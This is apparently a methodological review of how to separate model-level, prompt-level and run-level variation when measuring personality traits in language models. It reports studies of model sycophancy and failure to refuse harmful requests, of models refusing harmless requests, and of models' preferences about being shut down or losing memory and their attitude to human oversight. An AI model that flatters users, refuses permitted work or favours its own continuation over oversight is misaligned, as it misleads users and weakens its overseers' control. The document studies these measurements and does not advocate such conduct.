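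Here the prompt specified the trait that both measures were meant to detect. In GPT-4o, the level of extraversion in the prompt correlated at 0.98 with the questionnaire score and at 0.83 with the extraversion of the posts. If the instruction were the only link between the two measures, their correlation would be about 0.98 × 0.83 = 0.81 for those prompts. The instruction alone could therefore account for a correlation as strong as the reported average. The human figure of 0.38 is not directly comparable, because it describes people who had not been assigned a personality, many of them presumably near the middle of the scale. A harder test would correlate the two measures among personas that share the same adjectives and differ only in their biographies.

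The result shows that prompts can control how a model presents itself. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says that models can reliably change the personality they mimic depending on the user, which raises safety concerns. If the model is treated as the individual, this finding concerns its flexibility rather than a stable disposition.

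Personas may also vary too little from one situation to another. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, likewise treat each persona as a person and divide the variance in its behaviour into between-person and within-person parts. They cite a study of Reddit users in which about 72 to 74% of the variance in personality measures was within people, a share that includes measurement noise. In their own tests, personas with fixed descriptions behaved almost the same in every situation and were far more consistent than real people.

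This could distort a raw correlation even if a simulation reproduced the correlations at both levels. Suppose two traits have an among-individual correlation of 0.5 and a within-individual correlation of −0.2. With a repeatability of 0.27, as in the Reddit study, the raw correlation is about −0.01. If the personas have a repeatability of 0.9, it is 0.43. Harry and Feng also argue that fixed personas cannot reproduce how a particular person responds to a particular situation, beyond what is typical of similar people, because the prompt doesn't contain that information. Their proof depends on two assumptions. Their alternative design, which gives each persona several identities to switch between, did not fully match real people either.

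### Self-reports and behaviour in 12 models

Several models are needed to study differences between models. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether a model's answers to questionnaires predict its behaviour in other tasks. They used 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four models each from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model completed the shorter Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, and they measured five kinds of behaviour:

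- risk-taking, from how many of 32 cards the model chose to turn over when some would end the game
- stereotyping, from how it matched social groups with good and bad words
- overconfidence, from its stated confidence in factual answers
- inconsistency, from how much that confidence changed when it reviewed an answer
- sycophancy, from how often it changed its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagreed

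Each model was run three times under every combination of three neutral system prompts (standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant") and three temperatures (settings that control how random the responses are). This gave 27 runs per model and 324 in total.

One set of regressions pooled 324 runs of 12 models and predicted each behaviour from the six self-reported traits. The regressions accounted for differences between system prompts and between temperatures but, as described, not between models. Their slopes therefore blend among-model and within-model relationships, like the ordinary slopes in van de Pol and Wright's simulated data. The P values are also likely to be too low, because runs of the same model are not independent.

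Pooling small and large models can hide opposite relationships between agreeableness and sycophancy. Han and colleagues expected more agreeable people to be more sycophantic. The slope was −10.46 in the six small models and 6.61 in the six large ones, both statistically significant, but 0.91 and not significant in all 12 together. The separate slopes still do not distinguish differences among models from variation within a model, because each group contains several models. The regressions for the Llama and Qwen families are even harder to interpret. Four models provide only four averages, which cannot determine slopes for six traits, so those estimates must depend partly on variation between runs of the same model.

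Han and colleagues also fitted separate regressions for each model, and their main result appears to come from these. About 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% that chance would give. The underlying percentages match counts over 12 models and five behaviours, so the 31.7% for openness is 19 out of 60. Together, the percentages imply about 84 significant links, 44 of them in the expected direction.

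A regression on the runs of one model can only describe within-model variation, and little of the variation here was meaningful. The system prompts were all neutral, and the regressions largely removed the effects of system prompt and temperature, leaving mostly random variation between runs. The questionnaires and the tasks were also separate prompts, so an unusually agreeable set of questionnaire answers could not influence the same run's answers to the moral dilemmas. This is like pairing a fish's boldness on Monday with its aggression on Thursday, after any hunger that affected its boldness has passed. More links were still significant than chance should produce, possibly because the settings had some remaining shared effect or because the tests were unreliable with only 27 runs.

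The human studies, by contrast, mostly compare people with one another. They suggest that more agreeable people conform more, not that a person conforms more when unusually agreeable. The 52% therefore compares a within-model result with an among-person expectation, and does not settle whether models that describe themselves as more agreeable are more sycophantic. Han and colleagues plot the models' averages, which are the right data for that question, but 12 models are very few. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, and models from the same family are unlikely to be independent.

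Agreement with human expectations was 82% for the largest Qwen model, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude, but 43 to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the interval for the largest Qwen model excluded 50%. If the results were independent, chance alone would put at least one of the 12 models' intervals entirely above 50% about a quarter of the time.

A second experiment by Han and colleagues gives clearer evidence about the effect of context. They told the models to adopt an agreeable persona and compared the results with those under the neutral prompts, controlling for the model. Self-reported agreeableness strongly predicted whether the persona was present, with coefficients from about 3.6 to 4.4 across three ways of writing the prompt, but sycophancy hardly did (−0.05 to 0.32). A persona that changes one trait but barely affects the other cannot create a strong within-model correlation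 between them. The social media posts differed because the prompt's adjectives directly described how the writer should come across.

Correlations between self-reported traits may also differ between levels. In a regression that pooled six instruction-tuned models, self-regulation rose with agreeableness. But when models were given a persona with high self-regulation, their self-reported agreeableness fell, after allowing for the other traits. This evidence is only suggestive because the two analyses use different sets of models and different regressions. A mixed model with separate covariance matrices for models and prompts could test for the difference directly.

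### Sycophancy and refusal in Gemini models

The choice of level also matters for AI safety. A company choosing between models may want to know whether the models that flatter users most are also the most willing to carry out harmful requests. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports a correlation that seems relevant to this question. Keough tested eight versions of Google's Gemini with 350 prompts designed to elicit agreement or flattery, such as false claims, requests for praise and unethical plans. Each model received the prompts with no extra instructions, with a direct instruction to correct false premises, and with a longer procedure for checking claims before answering.

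Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the eight models, was also the main judge. It scored responses, including its own, from 1 to 5 on sycophancy, untruthfulness and failure to refuse. The correlation between sycophancy and failure to refuse was 0.36. Keough concludes that failures "cluster", meaning that a response that gives way to the user in one respect tends to do so in others.

The correlation pooled all 8,830 individual responses, so it combines differences between the eight models, the 350 prompts and the three sets of instructions, along with any errors in the judge's scores. The direct instruction lowered average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16 and raised the share of responses that refused or challenged the user from 87.7% to 99.9%. These changes would produce a positive correlation even if all eight models were identical.

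The type of prompt has a more complicated effect. The table shows the results without extra instructions.

| Type of prompt | Average sycophancy | Responses that did not refuse or challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for praise | 3.27 | 42.5% |
| Approval of lifestyle choices | 2.32 | 3.3% |
| Flawed logic | 2.29 | 8.2% |
| Claims of authority | 1.98 | 13.9% |
| False assumptions | 1.94 | 6.1% |
| Approval of past misconduct | 1.81 | 0.0% |
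| Unethical plans | 1.72 | 15.1% |

Across the seven types of prompt, sycophancy and failure to refuse have a correlation of about 0.79, but without requests for praise it is about −0.26. The positive correlation therefore depends on that one type, in which there is usually nothing harmful to refuse. Unethical plans elicited the least sycophancy but the second-highest rate of failure to refuse.

There may also be a link among models. Without extra instructions, the Gemini 2.5 models were the most sycophantic, with an average of 2.64, compared with 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. They also refused or challenged the fewest requests for praise (43%, compared with 72% and 63%). But this compares only three generations, and even with all eight models, a correlation between their averages would need to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level.

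Keough acknowledges that the responses are not independent, because the same prompts recur across models and conditions. Allowing for this reduces the effective sample from 8,830 to about 1,716. This correction is reasonable for estimating average sycophancy over similar prompts, but the sample for studying differences between models is still only the eight models.

The judge could also have created part of the correlation. It scored all three traits in a single response, so an answer it judged bad overall could have received higher scores on every trait, just as an observer who thinks a fish is bold might count more attacks. When Keough had three other models judge a sample of 1,200 responses, the correlations between their sycophancy and refusal scores were 0.23, 0.26 and 0.41. Five people who rated 73 of the responses hardly distinguished the two traits. Their scores had a correlation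 of 0.71, compared with 0.07 for the original judge's scores on the same responses. The human ratings are weak evidence, since the raters were Keough, three relatives and one other person, but the size of the correlation clearly depends on the rater.

Researchers could reduce this problem by taking the sycophancy score from one judge and the refusal score from another, which Keough's published data would allow for the 1,200 responses. Errors specific to one judge would then no longer affect both scores, although biases that all the judges share would remain.

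## Separating models, prompts and response bias, 2026

Keough's eight Gemini models all answered the same 350 prompts. With this crossed design, researchers can separate differences between models from differences between prompts by comparing several models on one prompt and one model on several prompts. Two studies from 2026 used crossed designs to divide the variance in one trait at a time. A third measured how much of the difference between models comes from response bias, a tendency to favour one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the question.

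### Word ratings from ten models

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) rate 107,083 words on 14 scales. The scales covered qualities such as how exciting a word is, how strongly it relates to taste, and how feminine or masculine its meaning is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, always in a new conversation, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. For each scale, Kriegmair and Wulff fitted a mixed model with four sources of variation:

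rating = overall mean + word effect + model offset + model-by-word deviation + noise

Suppose the mean rating is 4 on a gender scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine). If the models on average rate "nurse" 1.5 points below that mean, its word effect is −1.5. A model that rates all words 0.5 points higher than the other models has an offset of 0.5, so its expected rating for "nurse" is 3. If its long-run average for "nurse" is 2.2, its deviation for that word is −0.8. Noise is the variation among the model's repeated ratings of the same word.

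Kriegmair and Wulff use different terms from biologists. They call the word effect "trait", although it describes the words, not the models. They call the model offset "bias", although biologists would treat its closest equivalent, a fish's individual value, as personality. They reserve "individuality" for the model-by-word deviations because they think individuality lies in how someone responds to particular situations.

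An offset could come from a habit of choosing high numbers or from a real difference in outlook, and most of the scales give no way to tell which. The two are easier to tell apart on the word-positivity scale, because each score is a positivity rating minus a negativity rating, so a habit of choosing high numbers cancels out.

On average, the word effect accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the model-by-word deviations for 16.9%. The deviations' share ranged from 4.8% for positivity to 34.0% for gender. In simulated data without real deviations, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to them, so noise cannot explain the result.

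The study estimates deviations much more precisely than offsets, because it has about a million deviations per scale but only ten offsets. With ten independent models, the true variance of the offsets could plausibly be anywhere from half to more than three times the estimate.

Kriegmair and Wulff also tested whether a model's deviations on different scales are related. They predicted each model's deviations on one scale from its own deviations on the other 13, then from other models' deviations on those 13. A model's own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as other models' deviations did, depending on the model.

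The deviations in this test were BLUPs, but the problem with the haggis BLUPs is much smaller here. Each rating came from a separate prompt, so the noise on one scale is unrelated to the noise on another. Any noise left after averaging five ratings can weaken a correlation between scales but not create one. Treating the BLUPs as exact also matters less with about 100,000 words than with 80 haggis.

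The test's result is also harder to interpret because subtracting the word effect removes most of what the models have in common, so other models' deviations are bound to be poor predictors. With the original ratings, the ratios were only 1.16 to 1.49. The ratio also doesn't show how much variance the deviations explained. A ratio of 3 could mean that a model's own deviations explained 60% of the variance and other models' 20%, or 3% and 1%.

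Related deviations across scales do not necessarily reflect a disposition either. A model that interprets "bat" as the animal would differ on several scales from models that interpret it as sports equipment. Kriegmair and Wulff also fitted each scale separately, so they did not estimate correlations between scales at any level.

### Originality and number of ideas

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured originality and number of ideas in the same answers. They asked 12 models for creative uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompt versions 100 times per model. One version told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, another told it to avoid generic ideas, and another contained spelling mistakes. An automated system scored each answer's originality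 from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted its ideas. The table breaks down the variance in each trait.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated run | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Haase and colleagues also analysed each trait separately, but their published averages allow a rough estimate of how the traits are correlated. The correlation between originality and number of ideas is about 0.20 across the 12 models and about −0.63 across the ten prompts. Prompts that elicited more original ideas tended to elicit fewer ideas overall, but more original models did not clearly produce fewer.

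Neither correlation is robust, because each depends on a few models or prompts. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas per answer, about three times as many as any other model, and without them the correlation across models is about −0.17. The correlation across prompts depends on two prompts, one with the instruction to be the most creative person and the other with the instruction to avoid generic ideas. Without them, it is about 0.13.

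### Response bias in 56 models

A crossed design cannot determine why one model scores higher than another on every prompt. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) addressed this by comparing items worded in opposite directions. Someone high in neuroticism should agree with the forward item "I worry about things" and disagree with the reverse item "I keep my cool". A respondent who tends to agree with everything will agree with both.

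They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. In their response equation, each respondent has a trait level and a response bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, the long-run averages are:

average on forward items = trait + bias

average on reverse items = 6 − trait + bias

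A person who averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items has a trait level of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait level of 3, the scale's midpoint, and a bias of 1.

Trait differences push the two averages in opposite directions, and bias pushes them in the same direction. If trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance between the averages is the variance of bias minus the variance of the trait. Dividing by the sum of those two variances gives the correlation, and rearranging gives the share due to bias:

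bias share = (1 + forward–reverse correlation) / 2

For the five traits, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people and between +0.61 and +0.81 in models. Response bias therefore accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation between people but 81 to 90% of the variation between models. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Without them, the correlations in models were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

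Some models leaned towards high ratings and others towards low ones, so the bias was not a general tendency to agree. Difficulty with words such as "not" does not explain the bias either, since leaving out reverse items that contained a negation hardly changed the correlations. Among the open models, larger ones were not significantly less biased. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their bias was similar to that of the median person.

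Like repeatability, the bias share is relative, so it can be high because bias varies a lot or because models hardly differ in the trait. Both seem to contribute here, since the models' estimated trait levels cluster near the midpoint. The figure of 81 to 90% may also be too high for the strongest models, because most models in the panel are open and half of the open ones have no more than about 7.5 billion parameters.

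Response bias can create correlations between unrelated traits. Suppose two traits are independent across models, both scales use only forward items, and each model has the same bias on both. A model's averages are then:

score on trait A = trait A + bias

score on trait B = trait B + bias

The traits do not covary with each other or with the bias, so the covariance between the scores equals the variance of the bias. If bias makes up 85% of the variance in each score, the correlation across models is 0.85. If one scale used only reverse items, with answers flipped so that a high score still meant more of the trait, the correlation would be −0.85.

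Mixing forward and reverse items reduces the problem. If a proportion p of the items are reversed, the score is the trait plus (1 − 2p) times the bias. With the same trait and bias variances as before, the correlation between the two unrelated traits becomes:

| Reverse items on each scale | Correlation across models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| 25% | 0.59 |
| 40% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0 |

The correlation would be weaker if a model's bias differed between the scales. Meyer and colleagues found that bias was most stable within one questionnaire and less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. If the biases on two all-forward scales correlated at 0.5, for example, the scores would correlate at about 0.43.

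Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in correlations between items. Across 29 scales and tasks, including measures of risk-taking, the average correlation between items was about 0.61 when nearly all the items ran in the same direction and close to zero when half were reversed. This average correlated at −0.95 with the proportion of reversed items in models, compared with −0.41 in people. Choice tasks have the same problem if, for instance, the risky option is always labelled B.

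Repeating the questionnaire does not remove response bias, because the bias is a stable feature of the model being tested. A mixed-effects analysis would count it as a lasting difference between models, just as it would count an observer's fixed opinion of a particular fish as a lasting difference between fish.

Some shared tendencies depend on what an item is about, so reverse items would not necessarily remove them. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variance in scores, compared with about 8% expected by chance. The component was related to how readily models attributed feelings and bodily sensations to themselves, and to how socially desirable the answers were. These two properties and four others explained only 22.1% of the variation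 in how strongly individual items were linked to the component. Even so, the result shows that models can score similarly on questionnaires about empathy and mindfulness without having a disposition that links the two.

### Four covariance matrices

The model with two matrices for fish extends naturally to a design where every model answers every prompt several times. For each of two traits, the equation is:

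score = mean + model value + prompt value + model-by-prompt value + run residual

The model value is how much a model's long-run average over all prompts differs from other models' averages. The prompt value is the effect a prompt has on all models, and the model-by-prompt value is a model's particular response to that prompt. The run residual changes each time the model answers. With two traits, each of the four levels has its own covariance matrix.

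In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) described a location or life event to models before giving them a personality questionnaire. Several locations raised both openness and extraversion in Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a location did this in every model, it would add to the covariance between the two traits at the prompt level. But CAMEL, an agent system built on GPT-4o-mini, became less extraverted across locations, so part of the effect belongs to the model-by-prompt level.

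The raw covariance is the sum of the four covariances. The contribution of each level to the raw correlation is its own correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of its two variance shares. Suppose the traits are agreeableness and flattery, and the shares are the same for both:

| Level | Share of variance | Correlation | Contribution to raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.06 |
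| Prompt | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Model-by-prompt | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Repeated run | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.24 |

The raw correlation between agreeableness and flattery is positive (+0.24) because prompts that elicit agreeable answers also tend to elicit flattery. Models that are more agreeable on average tend to flatter less, so a company that used the raw correlation to choose between models would wrongly expect the more agreeable ones to flatter more.

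Comparing agreeableness and flattery scores from different answers separates the levels. In this example, each trait's total variance is set to 1. When the two scores come from one model on different prompts, their covariance is −0.06, which comes only from the model level. When they come from different models on the same prompt, their covariance is 0.28, from the prompt level. When they come from two runs of one model on one prompt, their covariance is 0.24, so the model-by-prompt level contributes 0.24 + 0.06 − 0.28 = 0.02. Any further covariance between two traits scored in the same answer comes from the run.

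The correlation between the models' averages also depends on whether all the models answer the same prompts. If each model answers the same ten prompts five times, the prompt effects shift every average equally and don't affect the correlation, which is about −0.26, close to the true −0.3. If each model answers a different ten prompts, part of the covariance for prompts remains in the averages, and the correlation is only about −0.11.

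The creative-task results are a rough real example. Based on the variance shares, the correlation across models has a weight of about 0.46 and the correlation across prompts has a weight of about 0.12. The correlations are 0.20 and −0.63 respectively, so they contribute about +0.09 and −0.08 to the raw correlation and nearly cancel out.

No published study appears to have fitted this joint model to two traits of language models. Kriegmair and Wulff fitted each trait separately, as did Haase and colleagues and *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which partitioned the disagreement among seven models that scored the same texts. Han and colleagues included model, temperature and prompt as groupings in one of their regressions, but used the traits as predictors instead of estimating how the traits covary at each level.

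*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used the closest method. It estimated variances and covariances across two types of writing task, but it measured differences between writers, not between models. The raters were humans and AI systems.

Researchers might not need new experiments to fit the joint model. Haase and colleagues scored both traits in each answer, so their design allows estimates of all four matrices. Kriegmair and Wulff have published their ratings, which could provide three matrices for any pair of scales, with words in place of prompts. With these ratings, researchers would have to fix the covariance between runs at zero, because each rating came from a separate conversation.

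### The number of independent models

The model-level correlation depends on the number of models, however many prompts they answer. If the true correlation is zero and researchers know each model's long-run averages exactly, 95% of estimates will fall within these ranges:

| Independent models | Range of estimates |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| 10 | −0.63 to 0.63 |
| 25 | −0.40 to 0.40 |
| 56 | −0.26 to 0.26 |

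With ten models, even 74.9 million ratings cannot narrow the range of ±0.63. Researchers would need about 85 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation of −0.3 in the example, and more if they had to estimate the averages from a few prompts.

An estimate based on five models can be almost uninformative. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks, each run with four kinds of surrounding software. In a reliability analysis of five models, it estimated that 25% of the variance in their average scores reflected differences that would persist with other benchmarks and software, with an interval from 0 to 88%.

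*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) better tests whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour, a question Han and colleagues could not settle with 12 models. Each model answered 300 questionnaire items 30 times each, about behaviours typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests. Contreras compared each model's average scores with people's ratings of its answers to 20 ordinary requests.

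The average correlation between self-description and behaviour over five traits was 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.18). The correlation for caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, was −0.14. The highest was 0.40, for wordiness, but its interval included zero, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. The results are good evidence against a strong average link, but the estimates for single traits are imprecise.

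These calculations assume that the models are independent, but models from the same developer often share training data and methods. Kriegmair and Wulff's ten models include two Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models. If each pair behaved like a single model, the range of correlations expected when the true correlation is zero would widen from ±0.63 to about ±0.71.

Counting developers instead of models is not a reliable correction, because some models from the same developer are much more alike than others. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, found nearly identical profiles in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but clear differences between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In Plisiecki and colleagues' study, scores on the main component ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro differed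 by more than half that range.

Researchers could add a level for developers to the joint statistical model, much as quantitative geneticists account for families, but this would require several models from each of many developers. A simpler check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one developer at a time. Contreras did this and found that no correlation of 0.20 or stronger changed sign, which makes it less likely that one developer's models produced the results.

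### The choice of prompts

Each model's value is an average over the kinds of prompts researchers chose, so different kinds could rank the models differently. Contreras included ordinary rating items and short scenarios in which the model chose what it would do. The two formats were meant to measure the same tendencies, but their rankings of the 25 models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

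*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) varied only the format of the questions. Eight models evaluated 15 possible outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, in five formats. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes. In another, it could earn points by choosing an option that came with an outcome, and the level of that outcome rose until the model stopped taking the points. The main analysis used five models because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers.

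Only 12.4% of the variance in how models differed in their preferences among the outcomes was common to all five formats, and the other 87.6% changed with the format. In simulated data where the format had no effect, the analysis still attributed an average of 27.8% of the variance to it, but never more than 44.2%. Preferences agreed much better between similar formats. Averaged over the models, the correlation was 0.99 between preferences from a direct choice and from a prediction of that choice, but −0.29 between preferences from the direct choice and from a scale that described intensities in words.

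Adding question formats would improve reliability more than repeating the same questions. With five formats and five runs of each, the reliability of a model's set of preferences was 0.35. Doubling the runs would raise it to 0.38, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. Hung estimates that a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Some preferences were much more stable than average. With the same five formats, differences between models in their attitude to human oversight had a reliability of 0.89.

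Hung's result also affects how to interpret the word ratings, because a model's preference for a particular outcome is similar to its deviation for a particular word. Kriegmair and Wulff used only one wording of the instructions for most scales, so some of the 16.9% of variance they attribute to individuality could be specific to those wordings. They would need to repeat the ratings with different instructions to find out how much.
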